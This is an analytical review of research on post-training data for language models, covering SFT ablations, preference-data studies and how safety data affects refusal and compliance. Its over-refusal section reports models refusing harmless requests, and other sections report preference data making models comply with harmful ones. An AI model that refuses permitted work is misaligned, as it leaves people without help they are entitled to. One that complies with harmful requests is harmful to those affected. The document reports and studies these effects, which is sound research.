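| SFT mixture | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Big-Bench-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 12.4 |
| Without Persona data | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 68.3 | 13.5 |
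| Without math data | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 68.9 | 12.0 |
| Without WildChat | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 65.6 | 7.5 |

(Big-Bench-Hard is a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. A fourth removal, of the safety data, mainly affected safety.)

The Persona data consists of five synthetic datasets on math, Python and instruction following, which make up 30% of the mixture. When Lambert and colleagues removed all five together, the IFEval score fell by 19.2 points, and the changes on the other 11 benchmarks summed to nearly zero. The drop probably came from removing the instruction-following dataset, since the other four contain only math and Python problems, but this experiment did not test that dataset separately. It has 29,980 examples, about 3% of the mixture.

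Such a small dataset could have such a large effect because it closely resembles the test. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's instructions from 33 handwritten examples, which covered the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of instruction. The 7B version of Olmo 3 Think had about 359,000 instruction-following examples in its SFT mixture. After SFT, it scored 77.9 on IFEval but only 30.0 on IFBench, which uses different constraints and may also be harder.

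Without the math data, GSM8K fell by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0, which together account for about nine-tenths of the drop in the overall average. Lambert and colleagues also list GSM8K among the benchmarks that fall without the Persona data, but their table shows a rise from 76.2 to 76.8, well within the noise. It is puzzling that removing the Persona data made no difference to GSM8K, since that data includes almost 50,000 grade-school math problems.

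One plausible explanation is that the Persona math problems are redundant. Three of the five math datasets are Persona datasets, so the two removals probably overlap. Without Persona data, the mixture would still contain OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath-TIR, which together have about 114,000 math examples. Those may have been enough to maintain the GSM8K score and most of the MATH score. Training with the Persona problems but without the other two math datasets would show whether the Persona problems are redundant or useless.

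Removing WildChat had a broader effect. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 40%, from 12.4 to 7.5, and nine other benchmarks fell by between 0.4 and 2.7 points, though most of those nine drops would be unconvincing individually. Removing WildChat also shortened training by about a tenth. That could explain the small losses on the other benchmarks, but it is unlikely to explain the loss on AlpacaEval 2, because removing the math data or the Persona data shortened training far more and barely changed that score.

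### Questions and teachers in reasoning data

Reasoning models train on long worked solutions, which usually come from a stronger "teacher" model. A reasoning dataset therefore combines a set of questions with a teacher, and either could explain its effect. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately. Each experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and tested it on eight benchmarks in math, coding and science.

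They first compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of math and 14 of science, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher throughout. The best and worst coding sources differed by 17.2 points in average score across all eight benchmarks, and scores on the math benchmarks ranged from 38.6 to 58.8 depending on the math source. How the questions were produced did not predict the result. The two best math sources were OpenMath-2-Math, which scored 58.8 with questions written by a language model, and NuminaMath, which scored 58.5 with questions written by people.

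The skills also differed in how much they depended on matching questions:

| Questions used for training | Coding | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (OpenCodeReasoning) | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Math (OpenMath-2-Math) | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Organic chemistry textbooks | 8.4 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

Improving coding scores required coding questions, but math questions improved science scores as much as chemistry questions did. One of the two science benchmarks, JEEBench, is an engineering entrance exam that includes math, which may partly explain the science gains from math questions. Guha and colleagues point out that such transfer might disappear once a mixture covers math, coding and science.

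Guha and colleagues tested whether more variety helps by combining the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in each subject while keeping the total at 31,600 questions. With coding questions, the overall averages were 39.9, 41.3, 38.6, 37.0 and 36.4, respectively. One or two sources were also best for math and science. They conclude that quality matters more than diversity. But every source they added ranked below the ones already in the mixture, so average quality fell as variety rose. The experiment shows that adding weaker sources does more harm than their variety does good, but it doesn't test the effect of variety among equally good sources.

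The difference between one source and two is also less certain than the published standard errors of about half a point suggest. They come from testing the same model repeatedly and leave out variation between training runs. The one-source mixture should have nearly repeated the earlier run on CodeGolf, a forum for writing the shortest possible programs and the coding source with the highest overall average. But the earlier run scored 38.8 overall and 50.9 on math, while the later one scored 39.9 and 54.5. The 1.4-point gap between one source and two could therefore be noise, but the 4.9-point gap between two and 16 is harder to dismiss.

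Changing the teacher while keeping the questions had effects of a similar size:

| Teacher for the math questions | Math score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher for every subject, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and by 23 on JEEBench. A model's own benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. The model trained on coding questions with Phi-4-reasoning-plus as its teacher scored only 0.5 on the coding benchmarks. A score that low seems more likely to reflect a failure to produce code in a usable form than a lack of programming skill, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

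The choice of questions from a source also mattered. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or those to which it gave the longest answers, raised scores by about 4 points for math and 6 for coding compared with a random selection. Longer answers also mean more training tokens, so the datasets in this comparison weren't fully matched in size. Discarding answers that looked wrong brought no clear benefit in any subject. Enlarging a dataset by having the teacher answer each question 16 times worked about as well as using more questions.

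So it would be wrong to credit a gain in math, for example, to "NuminaMath" without saying which model wrote the solutions and how the developer chose the questions. The finding about variety is also limited to reasoning, because all eight benchmarks test it and a model could therefore specialize without lowering its average score. In the first Tülu study, where the tests ranged from math to open-ended conversation, the mixture of seven datasets had the best average.

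### Skills with one main source and skills with many

Following explicit constraints, open-ended conversation and competition math each depend mostly on one kind of data, while general knowledge improves a little with almost anything. The best evidence comes from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested the ingredients of Olmo 3's instruction mixture by adding them one at a time. They started with 100,000 examples from a general mixture, added up to 100,000 from one category, and trained an OLMo 2 model on the result. The changes from the starting mixture were:

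| Added data | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +12.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +12.1 | −8.6 | +1.4 |
| WildChat | −2.0 | +13.4 | +0.3 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Math | −7.7 | −0.4 | +7.6 | +9.6 | −4.9 | −0.1 |
| Code | −4.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| Science | −4.4 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +4.8 | −2.5 | +3.4 |
| Flan | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +4.6 | −1.9 | +1.9 |

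The large gains on IFEval, AlpacaEval and MATH each appeared with only one category of added data, so the longer training that came with the extra data can't explain them. These three results also match those from removing data from Tülu 3. GSM8K, unlike MATH, improved with several categories. Instruction-following data raised it even more than math data did, perhaps because the model got better at stating its answer in the expected form, and science and Flan data also helped. Coding improved only with code data, and most other additions made it worse. A source's side effects can be as large as its intended effect, since the math data lowered IFEval scores by as much as it raised MATH scores.

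Whether a skill has one main source also depends on what the mixture already contains. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the experiment for Olmo 3 Think, starting with 100,000 examples of math, code and science reasoning. This time, every category they added raised the AlpacaEval score, by 7.9 to 19.5 points, apparently because the starting mixture had so little ordinary conversation. The MATH score was already 74.6 and changed by less than a point with every addition except SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of verified reasoning problems, which raised it to 82.0. That gain is consistent with the OpenThoughts result on variety, because Guha and colleagues kept the total size fixed, while each addition here made the mixture larger.

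Ettinger and colleagues also replaced the code in the starting mixture with other code datasets. With NVIDIA's Nemotron code data, HumanEval fell from 35.4 to 22.6 and IFEval from 35.7 to 26.6. The effect of code data therefore depends on which dataset is used. They still kept some of every dataset they tested, reasoning that each generally helped on at least one benchmark. With the Nemotron data, only the GPQA score rose, by 2.0 points, and GPQA scores vary by about 1.5 points across repeated evaluations of the same model. With nine benchmarks, nearly any dataset would raise at least one score by chance.

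A skill can even come mainly from outside the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues used the same recipe to train an intermediate Olmo 3 Instruct model with and without starting from the Think SFT model. Starting from it raised scores by 5.6 points on MATH and 4.9 on HumanEval, but only 0.1 on AlpacaEval. A source's value also changes as the model improves. After Olmo 3 Think had finished SFT, further SFT on reasoning generated by Qwen3 32B made it worse, but the same kind of answers helped in the next stage as the chosen responses in preference pairs.

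## Which preference datasets improve a model, and what in them does the work?

Preference training changes how a model answers much more than what it knows. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, one at a time, starting each run from Tülu 2 13B, a now outdated SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2.

### Fourteen datasets on one model

| Preference data | Pairs | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
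|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
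| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The average, which also includes a safety category, ranges from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 before DPO. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of their starting value with every dataset. Truthfulness, measured by how well the model avoids common misconceptions on the TruthfulQA test, rose by up to 12.7 points, and instruction following rose by up to 8.6. The two Chatbot Arena datasets have the lowest averages only because they made the model much less safe. Without the safety category, the 2023 version would rank fourth.

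UltraFeedback did best. GPT-4 gave each answer in the dataset an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate scores gave a result 0.7 points higher than choosing it by the overall score. This difference may be noise, since each version was run only once. If it is real, it comes from the labels, because both versions used the same prompts and pool of answers. HelpSteer, which also has separate scores, matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs.

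Larger datasets also meant longer training, since the model made three passes over each. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange to UltraFeedback's size, the truthfulness score of the model trained on it fell from 67.4 to 56.2, no better than before DPO. Nectar's truthfulness score barely changed after the same cut. UltraFeedback still had the best average at equal size, 2.6 points ahead of Nectar, and it also came first with reinforcement learning in place of DPO.

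Ivison and colleagues then looked for the cause within UltraFeedback. They trained separately on three sets of 10,000 answer pairs, written by strong models such as GPT-4, middling models and weak models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They conclude that GPT-4's choice between two answers matters more than the ability of the models that wrote them. But these small subsets improved on the SFT model by at most 1.3 points, which left little room for differences. Two strong models' answers are also probably closer in quality than two answers from a mixed pool, and this narrower gap may have offset some of the benefit of better chosen answers.

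Splitting UltraFeedback by prompt source produced slightly more variation, with average scores ranging from 56.7 to 58.9. Flan V2 prompts improved truthfulness the most, and ShareGPT prompts improved instruction following the most. The 811 prompts from TruthfulQA itself did not raise the truthfulness score.

### Adding sources to a mixture that already works

While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 compared combinations of preference sources for the 8B model. The published trials have averages between 60.5 and 62.3. Some of them differ by only one source:

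| Source added | Average without it | Average with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat IF | 60.87 | 61.59 | +0.72 |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 61.83 | 62.27 | +0.44 |
| UltraFeedback prompts with new answers | 61.59 | 61.83 | +0.24 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 61.59 | 61.76 | +0.17 |
| Persona IF | 62.27 | 61.99 | −0.28 |
| Daring Anteater | 61.59 | 61.29 | −0.30 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT, added to the best mixture | 62.27 | 61.55 | −0.72 |

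Each of these additions changed the average by less than a point. The unused WildChat prompts appear twice because their effect seems to depend on the rest of the mixture. They slightly improved a smaller mixture but hurt the best one.

Most of these changes are too small to trust. The spread across seeds in Tülu 3's 8B SFT runs suggests that comparing a single pair of runs can reliably detect a change of about 0.6 points, and only the two changes of 0.72 exceed that. DPO runs may vary more or less than SFT runs. The published results also list the ingredients of the best mixture twice, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25, possibly because some unrecorded setting differed between the two trials. Using the lower figure as the baseline would reverse the sign of three of the seven changes.

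Larger comparisons are more informative. Ai2's best mixture beat UltraFeedback alone by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 points at 70B, though SFT runs at 70B are also much noisier. Using more distinct prompts helped, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the same prompts left the average about the same.

The Persona datasets show that a topic can matter in SFT but not in preference training. Preference pairs built from Persona math and code prompts failed to improve math or coding, and slightly lowered the average score. Persona IF raised IFEval scores, so Ai2 kept it in the final 8B mixture despite the lower average. A likely explanation for the gain is that the two answers in each Persona IF pair differ in the skill the data is meant to teach. Ai2 had GPT-4o relax one constraint in each prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected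 answer to the original.

### Better chosen answers or a wider gap?

Ai2 also kept the prompts of the public datasets UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref but generated new answers and ratings. The new versions produced better models than the originals, so the prompts don't explain the improvement. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of the quality of answer pairs, classifies preference datasets by where the answers come from and how they are labeled. The source of the answers and the labeling method both affect how good the chosen answer is and how much worse the rejected one is.

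In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied these two properties separately. They started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They scored the answers with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers from best to worst. They report averages over three runs.

Changing the chosen answer affected the AlpacaEval 2 score more than changing the rejected one. When the rejected answer was always the worst, changing the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5. On IFEval and GSM8K, however, changing the rejected answer had at least as much effect (1.4 points on each) as changing the chosen one (0.9 and 1.1).

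A better chosen answer also widens the gap if the rejected answer stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets to separate the two:

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
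| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

Rows with the same chosen score use the same chosen answers. Within those pairs, a wider gap added only 0.8 or 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while better chosen answers with about the same gap added 7.1 or 8.7. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly teaches a model to resemble the chosen answers. In a related test, they kept the best answers as chosen and used the model's own current answers as rejected. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from plain SFT on the chosen answers.

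### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same SFT model. They kept Tülu 3's preference prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one:

| Preference data (chosen over rejected) | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
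|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | several models | 63.0 |

Training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B worked as well as training on Tülu 3's data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Calling Qwen 3B weak needs some qualification, because it scores 63.1 on MATH, a competition math benchmark, against the SFT model's 31.2. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are cleaner evidence that a weaker model's answers can improve a stronger model. Qwen 1.5B scores about 10 points lower than the SFT model on GSM8K, yet training on its answers as the chosen ones raised the SFT model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

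Imitating weak answers can make a model worse, even when preference training on the same answers improves it. Geng and colleagues removed the answers by stronger models from UltraFeedback and used the rest to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A simpler experiment with a smaller Llama model shows how a model can go beyond its training examples. The model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

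Pan and colleagues' own theory allows for this. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent of each other, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues point out that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the trained model exactly matches the distribution of chosen answers, so it can't surpass them. But they trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. An answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones would gain a factor of about 1,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but under the formula, answers gain probability from being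 more common in the chosen set than in the rejected set, even if both sets are poor.

### Do the two studies really disagree?

Both teams started from the same model, so the starting model can't explain their disagreement. Part of the explanation is that they measured success differently. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where improving the chosen answers helped most, while Geng and colleagues use the average of 11 benchmarks. But training on the weak Qwen pairs also produced a good AlpacaEval 2 score of 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got by using the best UltraFeedback answers as chosen and the worst as rejected. This comparison is rough because Geng and colleagues used about six times as many prompts and the evaluation settings may have differed.

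The two studies may also cover different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Widening the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers helped until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains leveled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until the model writing them was about as good as the SFT model, and made little difference beyond that. Pan and colleagues' results would fit this pattern if most of their gaps were already wide enough and many of their chosen answers were worse than the SFT model's own. This is a guess, because nobody has scored both sets of answers on the same scale.

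The studies also differ in what they mean by "better" answers. Pan and colleagues selected individual answers that a reward model scored highly, perhaps for the same traits that raise scores from AlpacaEval 2's judge. Geng and colleagues switched to a stronger model to write the chosen answers and kept all of them, including the bad ones. When they compared models as sources of chosen answers, they used only the most successful pairing for each, which hides cases where a strong model was paired with an unsuitable source of rejected answers. In two such cases, choosing Qwen 72B's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made the SFT model worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behavior.

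The studies agree that a model learns little from pairs whose answers barely differ, and that very weak chosen answers limit the gains. Their results conflict on whether improving the chosen answers still helps once they are better than the model's own. A developer without access to strong models can reasonably start with weak pairs, but the two answers in each pair need to differ in quality. Curci and colleagues' attempt to train OLMo 2 1B on size-labeled pairs failed, which shows what can happen when a difference in style is easier to learn than one in quality.

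A preference dataset can still improve a model when some of its labels are wrong, as long as the chosen answers are better on average. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of the size-based labels on pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, but training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the original labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a stricter curation method, which removes pairs whose rejected answer scores at least as high as the chosen one.

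### Answers from the model itself

On-policy answers seem to help, but mostly in small amounts and alongside good data from other models. Ai2 found that adding pairs with one answer from the Tülu 3 SFT model worked better than using only other models' answers. On-policy pairs make up only about 7% of the final 8B mixture.

Pan and colleagues replaced part of their UltraFeedback data with pairs containing an on-policy answer. With high-quality chosen answers, a 10% share raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. A 20% share did no better. With lower-quality chosen answers, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.9 points, and that gain may be overstated. They measured it from a baseline of 25.8, which matches their result for pairs that prefer the second-worst answer to the worst. But the chosen answers in the new mixture have the same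 average score as the middle tier, for which the baseline was 26.7.

Their procedure doesn't fully isolate the effect of on-policy answers either. The SFT model wrote eight answers to each selected prompt, and the reward model picked the best. If that answer scored higher than the original chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the SFT model's answer became the rejected one. Some of the gain could therefore come from the higher quality of the chosen answers.

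The chosen answers can also all come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of its 3B sibling, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference instead lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of these changes fits their hypothesis, but the 0.4-point gain is small enough to be noise.

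## Which data makes a model refuse, comply or become less safe?

Tülu 3's safety datasets make the model considerably safer, but it keeps most of its safety score without them. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from the SFT mixture and retrained the 8B model, its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Of the other removals they tried, only removing the instruction-following data changed any benchmark score by as much, and that was on IFEval.

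### Is safety data separate from everything else?

Lambert and colleagues describe their safety data as "generally orthogonal" to their other datasets, meaning that each affects its own scores and leaves the other's alone. Their four removal experiments allow a check in both directions:

| SFT mixture | Safety | Average of the other 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 56.5 |
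| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Without Persona data | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Without math data | 93.5 | 55.0 |

Removing the safety data lowered the other 11 scores by 0.56 points on average. This might be a real effect, since it is nearly twice the 0.3-point range across seeds. But about 0.2 points of the drop come from using the best of five seeds as the baseline, and the run without safety data was about 12% shorter. No single benchmark changed by 2 points, which is roughly the smallest change that one pair of runs can detect. The largest losses were on DROP, a reading test (1.9), and on IFEval (1.8), while MATH rose by 1.1. If anything, the model trained with safety data was slightly more capable, contrary to developers' common worry that safety training makes a model less capable.

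The claim is weaker in the other direction, because removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2.1 points. This probably isn't just because safety data makes up a larger share of the smaller mixture. That share is 13% without WildChat, 18% without the math data and 17% without the Persona data, yet removing either of the latter two raised safety by less than a point. If the 2.1 points are not noise, something in WildChat itself makes the model more compliant. Nearly all of WildChat's requests presumably received an answer, so it may teach the model to answer whatever it is asked.

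The model trained without any safety datasets still scored 74.7. The base model can't account for all of that, because two other SFT models built on Llama 3 base models, RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2 8B, scored only 43.5 and 47.8 on the same tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in Tülu 3's general data, and some of those answers are probably refusals. If so, part of the model's safety comes from the models that wrote the answers, and deleting every dataset with "safety" in its description would not remove it.

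### Over-refusal and contrastive data

Over-refusal is when a model declines harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Safety data can cause it. If every training prompt that mentions killing is followed by a refusal, the model can learn to react to the word instead of the request. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this problem, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

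Contrastive data is meant to prevent this by pairing requests that a model should decline with similar requests that it should answer, so that the alarming word no longer predicts refusal. CoCoNot, the smallest of Tülu 3's three safety datasets with 10,983 examples, includes contrastive prompts, which Lambert and colleagues report helped keep the model from refusing safe requests. CoCoNot also covers requests where the reason not to simply comply is something other than harm, such as questions that lack necessary information or treat the model as a person.

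Because Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets together, the 18.4-point drop can't be divided among them. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix probably account for most of the drop, since they have 50,000 examples each, including adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful request. Before training, Lambert and colleagues removed the examples that overlapped with the safety tests (0.7% and 1.1% of the two datasets). The remaining examples may still closely resemble the tests, as the Persona instructions resemble IFEval, so the drop could overstate how much the data helps with unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

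Many safety scores combine harmful compliance with over-refusal. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. When such a score changes, you can't tell from the average alone whether the model became more willing to answer harmful requests or more likely to refuse safe ones.

### What Chatbot Arena's voters preferred

Preference data can undo much of the effect of safety data. Ivison and colleagues found this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Before DPO, Tülu 2 13B had a safety score of 91.8. DPO on votes from 2023 lowered it to 67.3, and DPO on votes from 2024 lowered it to 58.1. With the other 12 preference datasets, the score stayed between 89.5 and 93.1.

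These are single runs, but two separate sets of votes gave the same result, and both drops are many times larger than any change from the other datasets. People also labeled HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, and DPO on it raised the safety score to 93.1, so human voting in general isn't the cause. The training method affects the size of the drop, since reinforcement learning on the 2023 votes lowered the score by only about half as many points as DPO did.

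Ivison and colleagues inferred that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such preferences without deciding in advance what to search for. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert both answers in each pair to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data down into a few recognizable parts, then learns 32 features that describe how the answers differ. About four are active in a typical pair.
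2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model labels new pairs using only that description, and Movva and colleagues discard the feature if the labels don't match its values.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

In the Arena data, the strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the refusal feature appeared in 16% of pairs. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that voters chose. Some of the preference could still be a reasonable dislike of over-refusal. Avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by another 14 points.

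HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference. Complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount, so the annotators were not simply rewarding caution. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusals, and the model's behavior may depend on which dataset contributes more pairs on the subject.

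To test whether the anti-refusal pairs cause harm, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena votes. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, it picked the right answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores for other abilities, including math and instruction following, did not change significantly.

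This is good evidence that a small, identifiable part of the votes causes much of the safety problem. But the repaired reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the experiment didn't include training an assistant with it. Swapping labels also removes a bad influence and adds a new example of the behavior the developer wants, so the gain isn't the same as the leave-one-out effect of removing those 1,000 pairs.

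Deleting the refusals might not have been enough, because voters can still favor the more explicit of two compliant answers, and a filter that searches only for refusals will miss those votes. When Movva and colleagues excluded every pair in which either answer refused (8.8% of the data) and re-estimated the voters' preferences, the preference for sexual content was unchanged.

### Safety rises in SFT and falls in preference training

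Chatbot Arena is an extreme case, but a milder version of the same decline appears in models whose developers chose their preference data carefully. The safety scores of the three Tülu 3 models were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

All three scores fell during DPO, even though Ai2 took some of its preference prompts from the same safety datasets it used in SFT. If both answers to a safety prompt are refusals, the pair does little to reinforce refusing, while thousands of other pairs reward the more helpful answer.

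*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examines the same question in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, using a broader measure than refusal. Each of its 43,960 test requests forces a choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. Claude 4 Opus wrote sample answers ranging from strongly opposing each value to strongly favoring it, and a judge model uses them to rate Olmo's answer on a seven-point scale for both values. The value with the higher rating wins, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a score for each of 265 values.

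The scores changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during the earlier Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning, where the rewards came only from checkable answers. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma and age-appropriateness, rose in SFT. The study attributes this rise to safety datasets such as WildGuard, but it did not retrain the model without them. The safety values fell in DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. The decline in safety values has more support, since Goodfire's separate analysis traced increased compliance with harmful requests to particular preference pairs.

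### Values or just refusals?

These value scores are hard to interpret because a model can express many values by refusing. If a user asks for help copying a protected work, the sample answer that most strongly favors intellectual property rights is a refusal. A model that refuses more often will therefore score higher on intellectual property, child development and many other values, even if only its refusal rate has changed.

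The study calculated how often the sample answers most favorable to each value were refusals. Across 12 leading models of 2025, this refusal rate often predicted how a model ranked its values. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparent difference in values may therefore have been a difference in how readily the models refuse.

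A revised test used requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and sample answers without refusals. The values previously linked to refusal still tended to rise and fall together, so training seems to change something broader than the refusal rate. This could still be a single general tendency toward caution rather than many separate values.

The study also ran DPO on 16,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. With swapped labels, the values linked to refusal rose, and the changes were larger than with the original labels. The two runs used identical prompts and answers, so the labels caused the difference. The larger changes with swapped labels suggest that the SFT model was easier to push toward caution than away from it.

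But labeling the safer answers as chosen doesn't always make the model safer. When the study trained the same SFT model on HH-Harmless, the part of HH-RLHF that deals with harmful requests, the model became less safe even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. A likely reason is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than the model's own answers. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO tends to pull a model toward the chosen answers. So "HH-RLHF improves safety" is not a reliable summary of Ivison and colleagues' result, which came from training an older model on the whole dataset. A model that starts out safer can lose more safety from the same pairs.

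WildChat's effect on safety is similarly inconsistent. Removing it from Tülu 3's mixture, which had more than 100,000 safety examples, raised the safety score. But extra training on WildChat alone, after Olmo 3's SFT was complete, moved the model's values toward safety, and using only the safer half of the conversations moved them further. The two experiments also used different measures.

### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

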